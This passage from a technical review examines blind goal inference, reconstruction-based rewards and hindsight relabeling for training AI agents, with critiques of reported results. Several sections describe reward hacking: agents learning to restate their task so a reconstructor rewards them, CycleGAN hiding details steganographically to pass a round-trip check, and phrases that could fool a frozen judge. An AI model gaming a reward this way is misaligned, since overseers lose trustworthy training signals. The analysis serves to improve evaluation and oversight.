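Under the heading "No Evidence, No Question", the reconstructor's prompt instructs the model to answer "N/A" if the search results don't support the details in the queries, or if several questions remain plausible. The reconstructor therefore has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, as well as guess the question. One question was which pianist born in 1954 composed *Wenji*. The search returned a different musician, Liu Wenjin, born in 1937, and the run received a low reward. The prompt also requires the reconstructed question to justify every search step, which assumes that the agent wasted none.

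An and colleagues train the agent by comparing runs within a group. The agent attempts each question five times, and each attempt j receives an *advantage*

Aⱼ = (rⱼ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the agent's choices in runs with a positive advantage more likely and those in runs with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits how far the agent can drift from the original model.

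Rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 produce practically the same advantages as 0.81, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79, so it doesn't matter if the similarities are close together or if some questions are easier to reconstruct than others. But when five runs are about equally good, chance differences in the reconstructor's wording can determine which one the agent learns from.

### Leakage

*Leakage* occurs when the reconstructor recovers the instruction from traces in the trajectory without having to interpret the behavior. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, a leak is a part of the trajectory that depends on the instruction even when the agent's goal stays the same. To identify one, we can ask whether the detail would still be there if the agent had read the instruction and then pursued something else. The main channels are:

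- The agent's written reasoning, which often restates the task. *AgentBrew* (2026) removes it before inferring what a run accomplished, because the agent wrote it with the instruction in view.
- Search queries. Many agents begin by pasting the whole question into the search box.
- The final answer. "Edward Keonjian lived longer than George Adomian" reveals nearly all of the question.
- Other typed text, such as form entries, file names, notes and descriptions of code changes.
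- Page titles and other text that the environment returns. A shop's results page usually repeats the query in its heading and web address, so masking what the agent typed doesn't remove it. In screenshots, a filter has to find the words in the image and cover them.

Some of these traces are also evidence of the agent's goal. The agent that typed "deodorant killer" into a shop's search box was repeating its instruction, but it was also looking for that product. Deleting the query stops it from leaking the instruction, but also removes one of the best clues to what the agent was doing.

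An and colleagues compromise by dropping the final answer and masking only the names in the queries. A small language model finds names of people, organizations and places, along with miscellaneous names such as titles, and replaces them with labels. The search results stay unmasked, so the reconstructor has to find the missing names there. To test this filter, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with four versions of the reconstructor's input and measured the agent's average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks.

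| What the reconstructor saw | Agent's accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Raw queries and search results | 0.545 |
| Raw queries, search results and final answer | 0.561 |
| Search results only | 0.584 |
| Queries with names masked, and search results | 0.606 |

Masking the names raised accuracy by 0.061 over raw queries, which is good evidence that raw queries are a poor basis for this reward. When the reconstructor can copy the question from a query, runs with bad searches score about as well as runs with good ones, so the agent learns little about searching.

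The researchers conclude that the final answer is a harmful shortcut too, but their figures don't show this. Adding it to the raw queries improved accuracy from 0.545 to 0.561. Perhaps the raw queries had already revealed the question, so adding the answer leaked little more and rewarded the agent for clearer answers. The paper doesn't test adding the final answer to the masked queries, which would show whether excluding it helps.

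The advantage of masked queries over search results alone is also less certain than the averages suggest. More than half of it comes from Bamboogle, a benchmark with only 125 questions, where masked queries scored 0.608 and search results alone scored 0.520. On the 2WikiMQA benchmark, search results alone did better. The paper gives one score per condition, without the variation between repeated training runs.

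These experiments measure leakage only through its effect on the trained agent. A tester could measure it directly by giving an agent one task and switching it to another before it begins. If the reconstructor names the abandoned task, it is relying on traces of the first instruction. As a second check, the tester can show the reconstructor only the opening screenshot. If the table holds only a container and a bowl, the reconstructor may guess the task correctly without using the robot's movements.

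### Comparison with an informed judge

An and colleagues also trained the same agents with a reward from a language-model judge that scored each run against a rubric (a fixed list of criteria). The table below compares the resulting accuracies and those of Search-R1, a method that rewards agents for matching known correct answers.

| Agent | Rubric judge | Cycle-Consistent Search | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
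| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.580 | 0.606 | 0.601 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.579 | 0.636 | 0.649 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.624 | 0.662 | 0.649 |

Reconstruction did better than the rubric judge on all three models and came close to or exceeded the results of training with correct answers. On ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of open-ended research tasks, its scores were about 10% higher than the rubric judge's for Qwen2.5-7B and 8% higher for Qwen3-4B.

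However, the result for the largest model depends on one benchmark. On TriviaQA, the 32-billion-parameter agent scored 0.556 when trained with the rubric judge and 0.896 when trained with reconstruction. The two smaller agents trained with the rubric judge scored 0.865 and 0.893 on it, and the large model scored 0.881 with a search prompt and no training. The 0.556 therefore looks like a failed training run or a grading problem. Without TriviaQA, the rubric judge leads on this model, by 0.636 to 0.623.

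The lead on the two smaller models is more consistent, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the question. According to the paper's appendix, the rubric judge assessed whether the final answer was accurate and met the user's need, whether the queries developed sensibly, and whether the answer reflected the evidence. It must therefore have received the final answer and the search, and presumably the question, though the paper doesn't print its prompt. The reconstructor received neither the question nor the final answer, and the names in the queries it received were masked. It was also subject to the rule against guessing without evidence, and its output was converted into a finely graded similarity score. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

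The leakage experiment suggests that hiding the question wasn't enough. With raw queries, the reconstructor also couldn't see the question, but it produced an agent with an accuracy of 0.545, well below the rubric judge's 0.580. Hiding the instruction helped only when combined with a filter that changed what counted as a good run.

A fairer test would give both judges the same masked queries and search results, and the same rule about evidence. One judge would reconstruct the question, while the other would see it and predict how well the run supports it. The tester would also need to put both sets of scores on the same scale. Even then, a difference in the trained agents' accuracy would show which reward works better, but not whether the informed judge had misread what any agent was trying to do.

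### Learning to restate the task

An agent trained on reconstruction has an incentive to state its task. Suppose that in one of five attempts it happens to put the whole question in its first query, and in the others it breaks the question into parts. If the searches are about equally good, the reconstructor will probably recover the question most accurately from the first attempt. That attempt gets the highest advantage, so the agent becomes more likely to start that way. Over many rounds, even without any intention to deceive, it can learn to spend its effort on making the question easy to recover instead of answering it.

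Masking names reduces the incentive but doesn't eliminate it. An and colleagues describe a run that earned a high reward for the question "Which scientist lived longer, George Adomian or Edward Keonjian?" The agent used the question as its first query. Masking replaced the names with labels but left the words asking which scientist lived longer, and both names appeared in the search results. The agent went on to find both men's dates, so it deserved the reward, but the reconstructor had most of the question before it read any results.

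Dates, numbers, and descriptions that contain no names also pass through the filter. An agent could write "the world's tallest building" instead of "Burj Khalifa" and let the search results supply the name. An instruction such as "sort these files by size" has no names to mask. A coding agent could put such an instruction in a comment, and a web agent could type it into any open text field.

Systems trained on round trips have exploited this kind of loophole before. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) studied a pair of image networks, one that turned aerial photographs into maps and one that turned the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded the pair when the round trip returned the original photograph. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the map showed plain gray there, because the first network had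 hidden the details in variations too faint to see. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that the hidden signal satisfied the round-trip requirement without the network learning the transformation its designers wanted.

In CycleGAN, both networks changed during training and could adapt to each other. One reason to freeze the reconstructor is that it then can't develop a shared code with the agent. But Chu and colleagues also searched for inputs that would fool the second network while it stayed fixed, and found that an invisible change to almost any map could make the network produce a photograph of their choice. An agent might likewise find phrases that lead a frozen reconstructor to the right question. Paraphrasing the agent's text before reconstruction could disrupt such phrases, much as JPEG compression disrupted the invisible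 changes to the maps, but it wouldn't stop an agent from restating its task in plain words.

Models don't always act on the incentive. Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a model for translating English sentences into another language and back. Because the model might learn to write nonsense in the other language as long as the English came back intact, they scored the intermediate text with separate language models. By this measure, the text became more fluent in five of six languages. It also became closer to human translations in all six. For an agent, the corresponding check is to measure its actual results during training. If the reward and the overlap between its text and the instruction both rise but its results don't improve, it is probably learning to restate the task.

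### A recoverable question and a correct answer

An agent that searches honestly can still answer wrongly, even if its searches reveal the question perfectly. In the example of the two scientists, the search results show that Keonjian lived from 1909 to 1999 and Adomian from 1922 to 1996. If the agent then wrongly answered "Adomian", the reward wouldn't change, because the reconstructor isn't given the final answer. The training update covers the agent's whole output, so it would make the wrong answer slightly more likely along with the good search. The method presumably improves accuracy because a model that has the right evidence usually interprets it correctly.

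The evidence can also be wrong. If a page gives the wrong birthplace for an architect, the agent can look up the population of the wrong city, and the original question will still be clear from the run. Physical tasks have the same problem, as in the run that ended short of the laundry room.

A correct run can also make the question hard to recover. If an agent already knows the answer and doesn't search, the reconstructor has no searches from which to infer the question, so the reward encourages unnecessary ones. The reward also penalizes general requests, such as one for any sushi restaurant, because even a perfect booking is more specific than the request. Comparing runs within a group removes some of this penalty, since it affects every booking, but the comparison also favors whichever run makes the request most explicit.

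## Describing what a failed run accomplished

A developer who wants an agent to learn from a failed run needs an instruction that fits what the agent did, which is a problem much like blind goal inference. *Hindsight relabeling* replaces the original instruction with a description of what the run accomplished and trains the agent on the run paired with that description. The description must not repeat the instruction that the agent failed to carry out. If the container run kept the label "put the green container in the bowl", the robot would learn that stopping short of the bowl counts as success.

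Hindsight relabeling describes what the agent accomplished, whereas blind goal inference identifies what it intended. "Move the green container toward the bowl" is a correct hindsight label for the container run even if the gripper only bumped the container. A model can therefore relabel runs well and still be a poor judge of what the agent was trying to do. But both tasks require a description of behavior that the original instruction hasn't distorted, and researchers have tried several ways of getting one.

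### From positions to sentences

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the technique with the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it. This lesson depends only on the puck's path, not on where the player was aiming.

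In their setup, each goal g has a test f_g(s) that returns 1 if the state s satisfies the goal and 0 if it doesn't. They assume that a function m can find a satisfied goal for any state:

f_m(s)(s) = 1 for every s

When a robot arm pushes a box toward a target position, m(s) is the position of the box. Training uses each run twice, once with its original goal and once with the goal it reached at the end. This works because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses, but not what those actions do to the box. In one test, an agent had to match a target string of bits by flipping one bit at a time, and only a complete match counted. A standard algorithm solved the task for up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 with it.

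When instructions are in words, m is no longer obvious. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023) points out that there is no clear way to turn a state into an instruction, and that one state can satisfy several, such as "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow". *RELACE* (2026) avoids this translation by putting the run's final observation into the agent's prompt as the target and comparing how probable the agent's recorded actions were with and without it. No model has to describe the outcome, so none can invent one, but the final screen may also contain much that the agent had no part in.

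Sumers and colleagues used the vision-language model Flamingo in place of m. An agent in a simulated house received the instruction "Lift an object" about 10,000 times. Flamingo then answered the question "What is this object?" about the last image of each run, and the researchers retrained the agent with the answers as instructions, for example "Lift a plane". The agent's success at lifting the requested object rose from 7%, about chance, to 64%. With perfect labels from the simulator, it reached 98%. In another experiment, an agent learned either names or colors from the same runs, depending on which question Flamingo had answered.

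Only 55% of Flamingo's answers contained the right name. Showing it 32 labeled examples beforehand raised this to 77%, but the retrained agent's success fell to 53%. Without the examples, Flamingo's wrong answers often named none of the ten objects in the room, so they did little harm. With the examples, it almost always named one of the ten, and when the lifted object was hard to recognize, it often chose something in the background. Discarding the less confident half of these answers raised the agent's success to 79%.

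The original instruction was the same for every run, so it can't explain these errors. Flamingo based its guesses on the kind of answer given in the examples. A model biased toward a few familiar robot tasks could misidentify a goal in the same way.

### Learning from Hindsight, step by step

Xu and colleagues relabel runs while the robot is still learning. In their simulations, the robot attempts each instruction eight times and learns from the differences in reward within the group, as in Cycle-Consistent Search. If all eight attempts fail, the rewards are equal and the robot learns nothing. Their method, Learning from Hindsight, recovers a training signal from such groups:

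1. If the average reward in a group is below 0.8, the method picks one of the failed attempts at random.
2. A vision-language model watches the video, with a list of the objects in the scene, and decides whether the robot did anything meaningful. If it answers "Nothing", the method discards the attempt.
3. Otherwise, the model writes an instruction of under 20 words that describes what the robot did, such as "put the tape in the bowl".
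4. In a separate query, the same model scores all eight attempts against the new instruction. A success scores 1, a failure 0 and an unclear case 0.5.
5. The robot trains on the group twice, once with the original instruction and rewards and once with the new ones.

The paper describes the relabeling model as seeing only the video and the object list. However, the prompt in its appendix also includes the original instruction, along with a warning that the robot may have done something different and a direction not to copy the instruction. If the experiments used this prompt, the relabeler had the original instruction, and the results can't show how well a model would do without that instruction. Another rule restores the original reward when the new instruction differs from the old one only in case and punctuation. A paraphrase such as "place the green container into the bowl" would not trigger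 this rule, so only the scoring query could catch it.

All eight attempts share one new instruction because scores on different tasks wouldn't be comparable. Whether training reinforces or discourages an "unsure" attempt therefore depends on how the other attempts score. Suppose one attempt succeeds at the new task (scoring 1), two are unclear (0.5 each) and five fail (0 each). The average is 0.25, so the unclear attempts are 0.25 above it and the success is 0.75 above it. Training reinforces each unclear attempt a third as strongly as the success. If most attempts in the group succeeded, training would discourage the unclear ones.

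The robot produced these runs while following a different instruction, so the training update has to correct for the mismatch. For the action aₜ that the robot took after the observation oₜ, the correction is

P(aₜ | oₜ, new instruction) / P(aₜ | oₜ, original instruction)

The exact method multiplies these ratios over the current step and all earlier ones. In Xu and colleagues' runs, the median product was about 2 × 10⁻¹², which makes training unworkable. Xu and colleagues therefore use only the current step's ratio, which has a median of 0.94, and accept a small bias.

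The product is close to the likelihood ratio a tester would get by replaying the run under each instruction. It overwhelmingly favors the original instruction because the robot chose its actions under it and small differences compound over many steps. Even if the new instruction describes the outcome perfectly, it can be a poor explanation of the robot's behavior.

On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, the method took 6 training steps to match the level that the same algorithm reached in about 30 without relabeling, so it needed roughly a fifth as many runs. On the real robot, which had to put the green container in the bowl, success rose from 0% to 56% (18 of 32 test runs) within 160 training runs, compared with 22% (7 of 32) without relabeling. Xu and colleagues trained the real robot only once with each method, so the usual size of the advantage is uncertain.

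The benefit depends on the new instructions matching the robot's behavior. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the instructions among groups in a simulated task, "close the microwave", but left the runs and their scores unchanged, the robot's success rate fell from 94% to 0%. Assigning random rewards to the failed groups also helped little, so the method doesn't work merely by giving the robot differences in reward to learn from.

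### Inventing goals for aimless motion

Xu and colleagues included the "Nothing" option because a model asked to describe a run usually produces an instruction, even when the robot moved only by accident. They don't measure how often this happens, but the robot learned more slowly when they removed the option. They attribute this to idle runs being given made-up instructions and then counted as successes. Removing the "unsure" option or the object list also slowed learning. They graph these comparisons but don't state the size of each effect.

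A blind judge would have the same problem. Hiding the instruction removes the prior P(g | i), but the judge still has its own prior P(g), formed from what it has learned about what robots and people usually do. It also divides probability among the goals it considers, so if "no goal" isn't one of them, some goal has to be rated most likely.

Suppose a gripper bumps the container toward the bowl. The recording has a probability of 0.02 if the robot was aiming for the bowl, 0.01 if it was aiming for the rack, 0.01 if it was aiming for the drawer, and 0.20 if it was moving aimlessly. A judge that considers only the three goals, with equal priors, gives the bowl a probability of 0.50. If it adds aimless motion as a fourth equally likely explanation, the bowl's probability falls to 0.08 and aimless motion gets 0.83. The first judge's estimate is so high because its probabilities for the three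 goals must sum to 1, even though none of those goals explains the recording well.

The "Nothing" option in Xu and colleagues' prompt covers only part of this case. The prompt defines meaningful behavior as physical contact with an object, so it filters out runs in which the gripper hovers or stays still, but not runs in which it knocks something over. The bumped container would pass the check and receive a label such as "move the green container next to the bowl". That label would be suitable for training because it correctly describes the outcome, but it would be a made-up account of what the robot was trying to do.

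A judge that identifies the robot's goal would need a stricter criterion, such as whether the gripper adjusted when the container moved. It would also need separate answers for behavior with no apparent goal and behavior that fits several goals, because the first is a finding about the robot and the second reflects the limits of the recording.

In one of the paper's examples, the label adds a purpose. The robot's instruction was to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the model relabeled the run as "pour the wine bottle's contents into the bowl", though the simulated bottle was presumably empty. The model may have drawn on what people usually do with bottles or on the original instruction, which names the same two objects.

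The scoring query can also fail to catch an invented goal. Its prompt presents the new label as what the robot "was instructed to" do, although nobody gave the robot that instruction. The scorer is therefore an informed judge with a false instruction, and anchoring would lead it to find the invented goal in the videos. To guard against this, the prompt requires a comparison of the first and last frames and warns that "narrating a plausible sequence of events is not evidence of completion". The paper doesn't report how often the scorer is right. A tester could measure how easily the scorer is misled by giving it labels from other groups and counting how many it approves.

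### What each stage sees

For text-based agents, the relabeling model reads tool calls and web pages instead of watching a video. It may also read the agent's own reasoning, which is one of the main channels of leakage. *AgentBrew* and *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) handle this differently.

*AgentBrew* trains agents that operate GitHub, Notion and PostgreSQL databases. Before relabeling a run, it deletes the agent's reasoning, because the agent may have written that a step was succeeding when the tool had returned an error. This also removes indirect traces of the original task. A model then receives the tool calls, the responses and a summary of the changes that took effect. But it also receives the task itself and is asked to "minimally edit the ORIGINAL TASK" until it matches what the agent completed.

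Making minimal edits to the original instruction is a reasonable way to label a run in which the agent finished three of five subtasks, since deleting the other two gives a correct label. It is less suitable when the agent did something else, because the model starts from the wrong task and is instructed to change little. The new label is also useless for checking compliance, because it is designed to resemble the original, so the resemblance is no evidence that the agent was pursuing the original task.

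Ding divides the work among several stages. The first screens out hopeless failures, and the second lists what the agent achieved, "regardless of the original goal". A relabeler then writes a new request from that list. It receives the original request as a "style reference only", with instructions not to reuse it. Finally, a verifier from a different developer compares the new request with the run.

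| Stage | Original instruction | Agent's reasoning | Record of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeler (Xu and colleagues) | Shown in the printed prompt | None exists | Video |
| Scorer (Xu and colleagues) | Replaced by the new label | None exists | Video |
| Relabeler (*AgentBrew*) | Shown, for editing | Deleted | Tool calls and responses |
| Outcome summary (Ding) | Told to disregard it | Included | Full run |
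| Relabeler (Ding) | Shown, for style | Not shown | Summary only |
| Verifier (Ding) | Not shown | Included | Full run |

In Ding's design, the relabeler receives the original request but not the run, and the verifier receives the run but not the request, so neither can directly interpret the run in light of the request. The separation is incomplete because Ding's runs include the agent's thoughts, which can reveal the request.

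### How accurate the labels are

Of these three methods, only Ding's comes with a human check of the labels. Three annotators judged whether each run was a correct and complete demonstration of its new request, without seeing the original request. For WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, they considered 94.1% of the labels valid when the relabeler alone decided, and 97.1% when the verifier also had to agree. For ToolBench, which tests the use of online tools, the figures were 92.3% and 96.0%.

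The WebArena figures amount to 10 invalid labels out of 169 without the verifier and 4 out of 137 with it. If the 137 pairs are a subset of the 169, as seems likely, the verifier removed 6 invalid labels along with 26 valid ones, which is reasonable when failed runs are plentiful.

Ding also removed parts of the method one at a time and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting labels:

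| Version | Agent's success on WebArena | Invalid labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 26.5% | 2.9% |
| Verifier is the same model as the relabeler | 26.0% | 4.4% |
| No verifier | 25.7% | 5.9% |
| Simple rules write the outcome summary | 24.6% | 6.0% |
| No screening of failures | 23.8% | 7.5% |
| No confidence cutoff | 22.3% | 15.0% |

The confidence cutoff, which lets the method reject a run instead of labeling it, made the largest difference. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' result for "Nothing" and with the gain Sumers and colleagues got from discarding doubtful labels. An independent verifier helped less. As printed, however, the algorithm can still accept its best label without consulting the verifier if the relabeler's confidence falls slightly below the cutoff on every attempt.

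Accurate labels explain only part of the improvement. Training only on successful runs gave 17.8%, and adding failures with randomly assigned requests raised this to 20.4%. In Xu and colleagues' microwave task, however, mismatched instructions eliminated the benefit. Perhaps a web agent can learn how a site works from a run with the wrong label, whereas the robot mainly had to learn which words go with which movements.

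One of Ding's two printed examples seems wrong. The agent had to list a user's open issues on the software site GitLab that had gone 30 days without an update. It found 11 open issues, filtered for recently updated ones, got 8, and reported that none were stale. The other three evidently were. The relabeler dropped the 30-day condition but kept the rest of the request, asking for "all open issues assigned to me", which concealed the agent's mistake. Both models accepted this, with confidences of 0.86 and 0.91, because the run had retrieved all 11 issues. But the agent's final answer counted only 8, so an agent trained on this run would learn to leave some out.

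The evidence from *AgentBrew* is indirect. On Notion, the trained agent completed 14.2% of the test tasks with the edited instructions and 7.1% with the original ones. Every Notion accuracy in the paper is close to a multiple of 1/28, which suggests that the test had 28 tasks and that the two results differ by only two tasks. The average score, which gives credit for partial completion, was also higher with the edited instructions (70.1, compared with 65.6).

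Its safeguard against bad labels weights each step by how much that step raises the log probability of the new instruction. GPT-5 sorted the labels into good and bad matches, and runs with bad matches tended to have low raw weights. The paper concludes that such runs contribute little to training. However, the method then divides each weight by the largest in the same run, so raw weights of 0.02 and 0.01 end up the same as weights of 2 and 1. A run drops out only if none of its steps made the label more probable.

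Neither paper tests the choice that matters most for anchoring. *AgentBrew* doesn't compare its labels with ones written from runs that keep the agent's reasoning, or with ones written without the original task. Ding doesn't compare relabeling with and without the style reference. The second test would take little work, since the outcome summaries already exist. The relabeler could write two requests from each summary, one with the original request in view and one without, and annotators could judge which describes the run better.

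## What is lost when the instruction is hidden

Hiding the instruction withholds information that the behavior may not contain. The loss depends first on how often someone who sees only the recording can work out the goal.

### How often blind readers recover the goal

Berkovitch and colleagues measured this on recordings of people using websites and Android phones, taken from datasets built to train agents. Each person had started with a task and carried it out. The researchers showed the screenshots and actions to people and models and asked them to infer the task. Two people who work on language technology each described 50 sessions per dataset. Spring 2024 versions of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro also described sessions, and annotators checked 100 of each model's descriptions per dataset. A description matched the original task if each satisfied the other, and matched it partially if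 only one satisfied the other.

| Reader | Web, match | Web, partial | Android, match | Android, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 13% | 76% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 22% | 57% | 26% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 42% | 59% | 19% |

On Android, the two people's descriptions matched each other 94% of the time, far more often than they matched the original task. Both people evidently interpreted the recordings the same way, and the details missing from their descriptions were not in the recordings. A better model could recover those details only by guessing what users usually want. On the web, the descriptions matched each other 81% of the time, about as often as they matched the task.

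GPT-4 often described the steps the user took instead of their purpose, and 12% of its web descriptions began with "Navigate". Both models sometimes included details that the user could hardly have known beforehand. For example, a model might describe a request to read recent news about Apple stock as a request to read one particular article, because the recording shows the user opening it.

These numbers provide little evidence about failed runs. The benchmark assumes that every session fulfilled its goal, and for the manual evaluation the researchers removed examples that didn't. They also removed web examples with faulty screenshots. In total, this eliminated 17% of the Android examples and about 5% of the web examples. In the remaining sessions, the last few screens usually show what the user wanted, whereas a failed run may never reach those screens.

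### A two-stage method for small models

Cohen and colleagues tried to infer goals with models small enough to run on a phone. One model first summarizes each step, using the steps before and after it as context. A second model, fine-tuned to write the overall goal, then does so from the summaries. They tested this on the same web dataset, which has 2,350 sessions averaging 7.3 steps, and on AndroidControl, which has 15,283 phone sessions averaging 5.5 steps.

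To score an inferred goal, a language model breaks it and the original task into separate facts, such as "the user wants a flight," "the flight goes to Los Angeles," and "the flight leaves on Friday." Precision is the share of inferred facts that appear in the original task, and recall is the share of original facts that appear in the inferred goal. The F1 score combines the two.

On the web sessions, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B scored 0.75 with the two-stage method and 0.66 when it reasoned through the whole session at once. The much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.73. On AndroidControl the method helped less, raising the small model's score from 0.59 to 0.63, the same as the large model's. One person compared the small model's two descriptions of each of 20 web sessions without knowing which method had produced which, and preferred the two-stage description in 12 cases and the other in 4, and rated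 4 pairs equal.

At first, fine-tuning taught the second model to invent details, because the tasks it had to reproduce contained facts that the summaries lacked. When Cohen and colleagues removed those facts from the training targets, precision rose from 0.76 to 0.81 and recall fell from 0.77 to 0.75. Training a blind judge to reproduce instructions word for word would probably teach it to invent details too.

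Experts also described 100 AndroidControl sessions, and their descriptions replaced the dataset's instructions as the correct answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro's recall rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with no change in its output. Evidently, many of the facts it had "missed" were in the instructions but not in the recordings.

### Newer tests

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) used logs from 90 phone users, who wrote a short statement of their intention when they switched apps. The models were given descriptions of a continuous stream of actions and had to find where each intention began and ended, then name it. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best among the models without special training, with an average embedding similarity of 0.32 between the inferred and stated intentions. Four small models fine-tuned on the benchmark reached 0.47 to 0.50.

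Finding the boundaries was a large part of the difficulty. The fine-tuned models got 97% to 100% of the segments right, Gemini 69%, and the other untuned models at most 24%. But even with nearly perfect boundaries, similarity reached only about 0.5. The fine-tuned models had also trained on earlier logs from the same users, so some of their advantage may come from knowing those users' habits and phrasing. The untuned commercial models are mostly from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

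*GUIDE* (Yang, Yu et al., 2026) recorded 54 novices thinking aloud as they worked on open-ended tasks in programs such as Photoshop and Excel. Their narration supplied the correct answers, but the models saw only 32 images from each short segment. Given four possible immediate goals, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right one 71% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the right goal was paired with each of the three alternatives separately, the model chose it in all three comparisons 65% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

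Novices get stuck, so these recordings resemble failed runs more than the others do. The models had to classify the users' state as one of nine options, and none was right more than 45% of the time. The most common error was labeling frustration or debugging as purposeful action or exploration. A judge that has this weakness and can't see the instruction would mistake an agent's errors for what it was trying to do.

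In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested models on formal planning problems, such as stacking blocks or routing delivery trucks. Each model received an average of about 14 candidate goals and a random selection of the agent's actions, and could name several goals as equally likely. GPT-5.4 included the right goal in 47% of cases when it saw a tenth of the actions and in 79% when it saw all of them. The small open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 67% and 97% under the same conditions, though it named nearly five goals on average when it saw a tenth of the actions. It also generated about six to nine times as much text per problem as GPT-5.4, which may explain its higher scores.

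GPT-4o scored about 44% whether it saw a tenth of the actions or all of them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on its general knowledge of such problems and failed to incorporate the evidence. Hiding the instruction would not fix a judge like this, because the judge would overweight its own prior instead. All the complete plans in this test reached their goals, so the test does not show how well models identify the goal of a failed run.

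### What the recording leaves out

When the instruction is hidden, the detail most often lost is how specific the request was. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest opaque phone case and the agent buys it. A blind judge may infer only that the goal was to buy a phone case. If the comparison with the instruction requires an exact match, it will reject this correct run. If it accepts a more general goal, it will also approve a run in which the agent bought an expensive transparent case. A similar problem arises when the judge infers too much detail, since it may name a brand and model the user didn't care about.

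A user's actions also may not show the reason for a choice. Cohen and colleagues point out that a user may have picked a flight for its price or for its departure time. One task in Berkovitch and colleagues' data was to book a truck with 12-inch wheels. The only such truck was also the cheapest, and both people who described the session wrote that the user wanted the cheapest one. In shopping tasks, people also had trouble telling why the user had picked an item when the task was to take the cheapest one or the first result. An agent that always takes the first search result seems to have compared prices when that result happens to be the cheapest, but it will take the first result next time even if another is cheaper.

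Prohibitions and limits on method are even harder to infer, because an agent often obeys them by doing nothing. If the instruction is to book a hotel without joining its loyalty program, a compliant agent doesn't join, but it might not have joined anyway. The recording is about equally likely with or without the prohibition, so the judge can't infer it. The judge can also miss violations. Ding gives the example of an agent that searches seven suppliers and picks one just above a price cap. Unless the agent typed the cap into a filter, a blind judge would see a thorough comparison and no sign of a broken rule.

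Some agents fail before their actions reveal the goal. An agent that has to cancel a subscription may get stuck on the login page, and the recording then fits almost any task that involves the account. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), four goal-inference models named the right goal 6% to 14% of the time after seeing a tenth of the trajectory, 28% to 36% after seeing half, and 44% to 56% after seeing all of it. The goal can be even harder to infer from a failed run than from a successful one cut short, because the agent may have gone in the wrong direction before it stopped.

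Finally, a blind judge can't use the instruction to pick out the moments that matter in a long recording. *FC-MIR* (2025), which presents a system for inferring phone users' intent, notes that real sessions contain a lot of redundant or ineffective activity. Yang and colleagues' recordings average 34 minutes, so 32 images spread evenly over one of average length would be more than a minute apart. A judge told that the user asked for an opaque case can look for the screenshot with the product description, much as Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier does.

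A blind judge has to select what to keep before it sees the instruction. In Cohen and colleagues' method, the step summaries lost 16% of the facts in the original task, and the second stage lost 18% of the remainder, for a combined loss of about 31%.

### The trade-off in numbers

Comparing the inferred goal with the instruction lets a blind judge help decide whether a run succeeded. Suppose this arrangement has a true positive rate of 70% and a true negative rate of 80%. These figures are invented. For comparison, the informed judge that Andrade and colleagues tested on VisualWebArena had rates of 90% and 47%. If s is the agent's success rate, the share of approved runs that are real successes is

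TPR × s / (TPR × s + (1 − TNR) × (1 − s))

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. The table below also includes the same informed judge when it wrote its criteria before seeing the run, which gave it rates of 84% and 71%. The middle success rate is a realistic one for training data, since Ding reports that standard methods discard 60% to 75% of collected runs as failures.

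| Judge | Successes discarded | Real successes among approved runs, s = 47% | s = 30% | s = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 10% | 60% | 42% | 16% |
| Blind (invented rates) | 30% | 76% | 60% | 28% |
| Informed, criteria first | 16% | 72% | 55% | 24% |

When the agent's success rate is 47%, the informed judge approves about 42 successes and 28 failures per 100 runs, while the blind judge approves 33 and 11. At 10%, the informed judge approves 9 successes and 48 failures, while the blind judge approves 7 and 18. Hiding the instruction increases the share of approved runs that are successes in both cases, but with a weak agent most approved runs are still failures.

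The blind judge's advantage over the plain informed judge doesn't depend much on the invented figures. An approval multiplies the odds of success by TPR / (1 − TNR), which is 1.7 for the informed judge and 3.5 for the blind one. If the blind judge approves 70% of successes, its approvals are more reliable than the informed judge's when it rejects more than 59% of failures, and more reliable than the criteria-first judge's when it rejects more than 76%. The criteria-first judge therefore achieves most of the improvement without hiding the instruction.

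Berkovitch and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the blind judge's true positive rate. If only exact matches counted, the two models from 2024 would approve 44–59% of successes and people would approve 76–80%. Accepting partial matches would raise the models' rate to 78–86%, but would also let through more failures, like the transparent phone case. We don't know how many more, because the data contain no failed runs, which are needed to calculate a true negative rate.

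The comparison step adds its own errors. When GPT-4o decided whether two task descriptions satisfied each other, it agreed only moderately with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.48 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Which uses can tolerate which error

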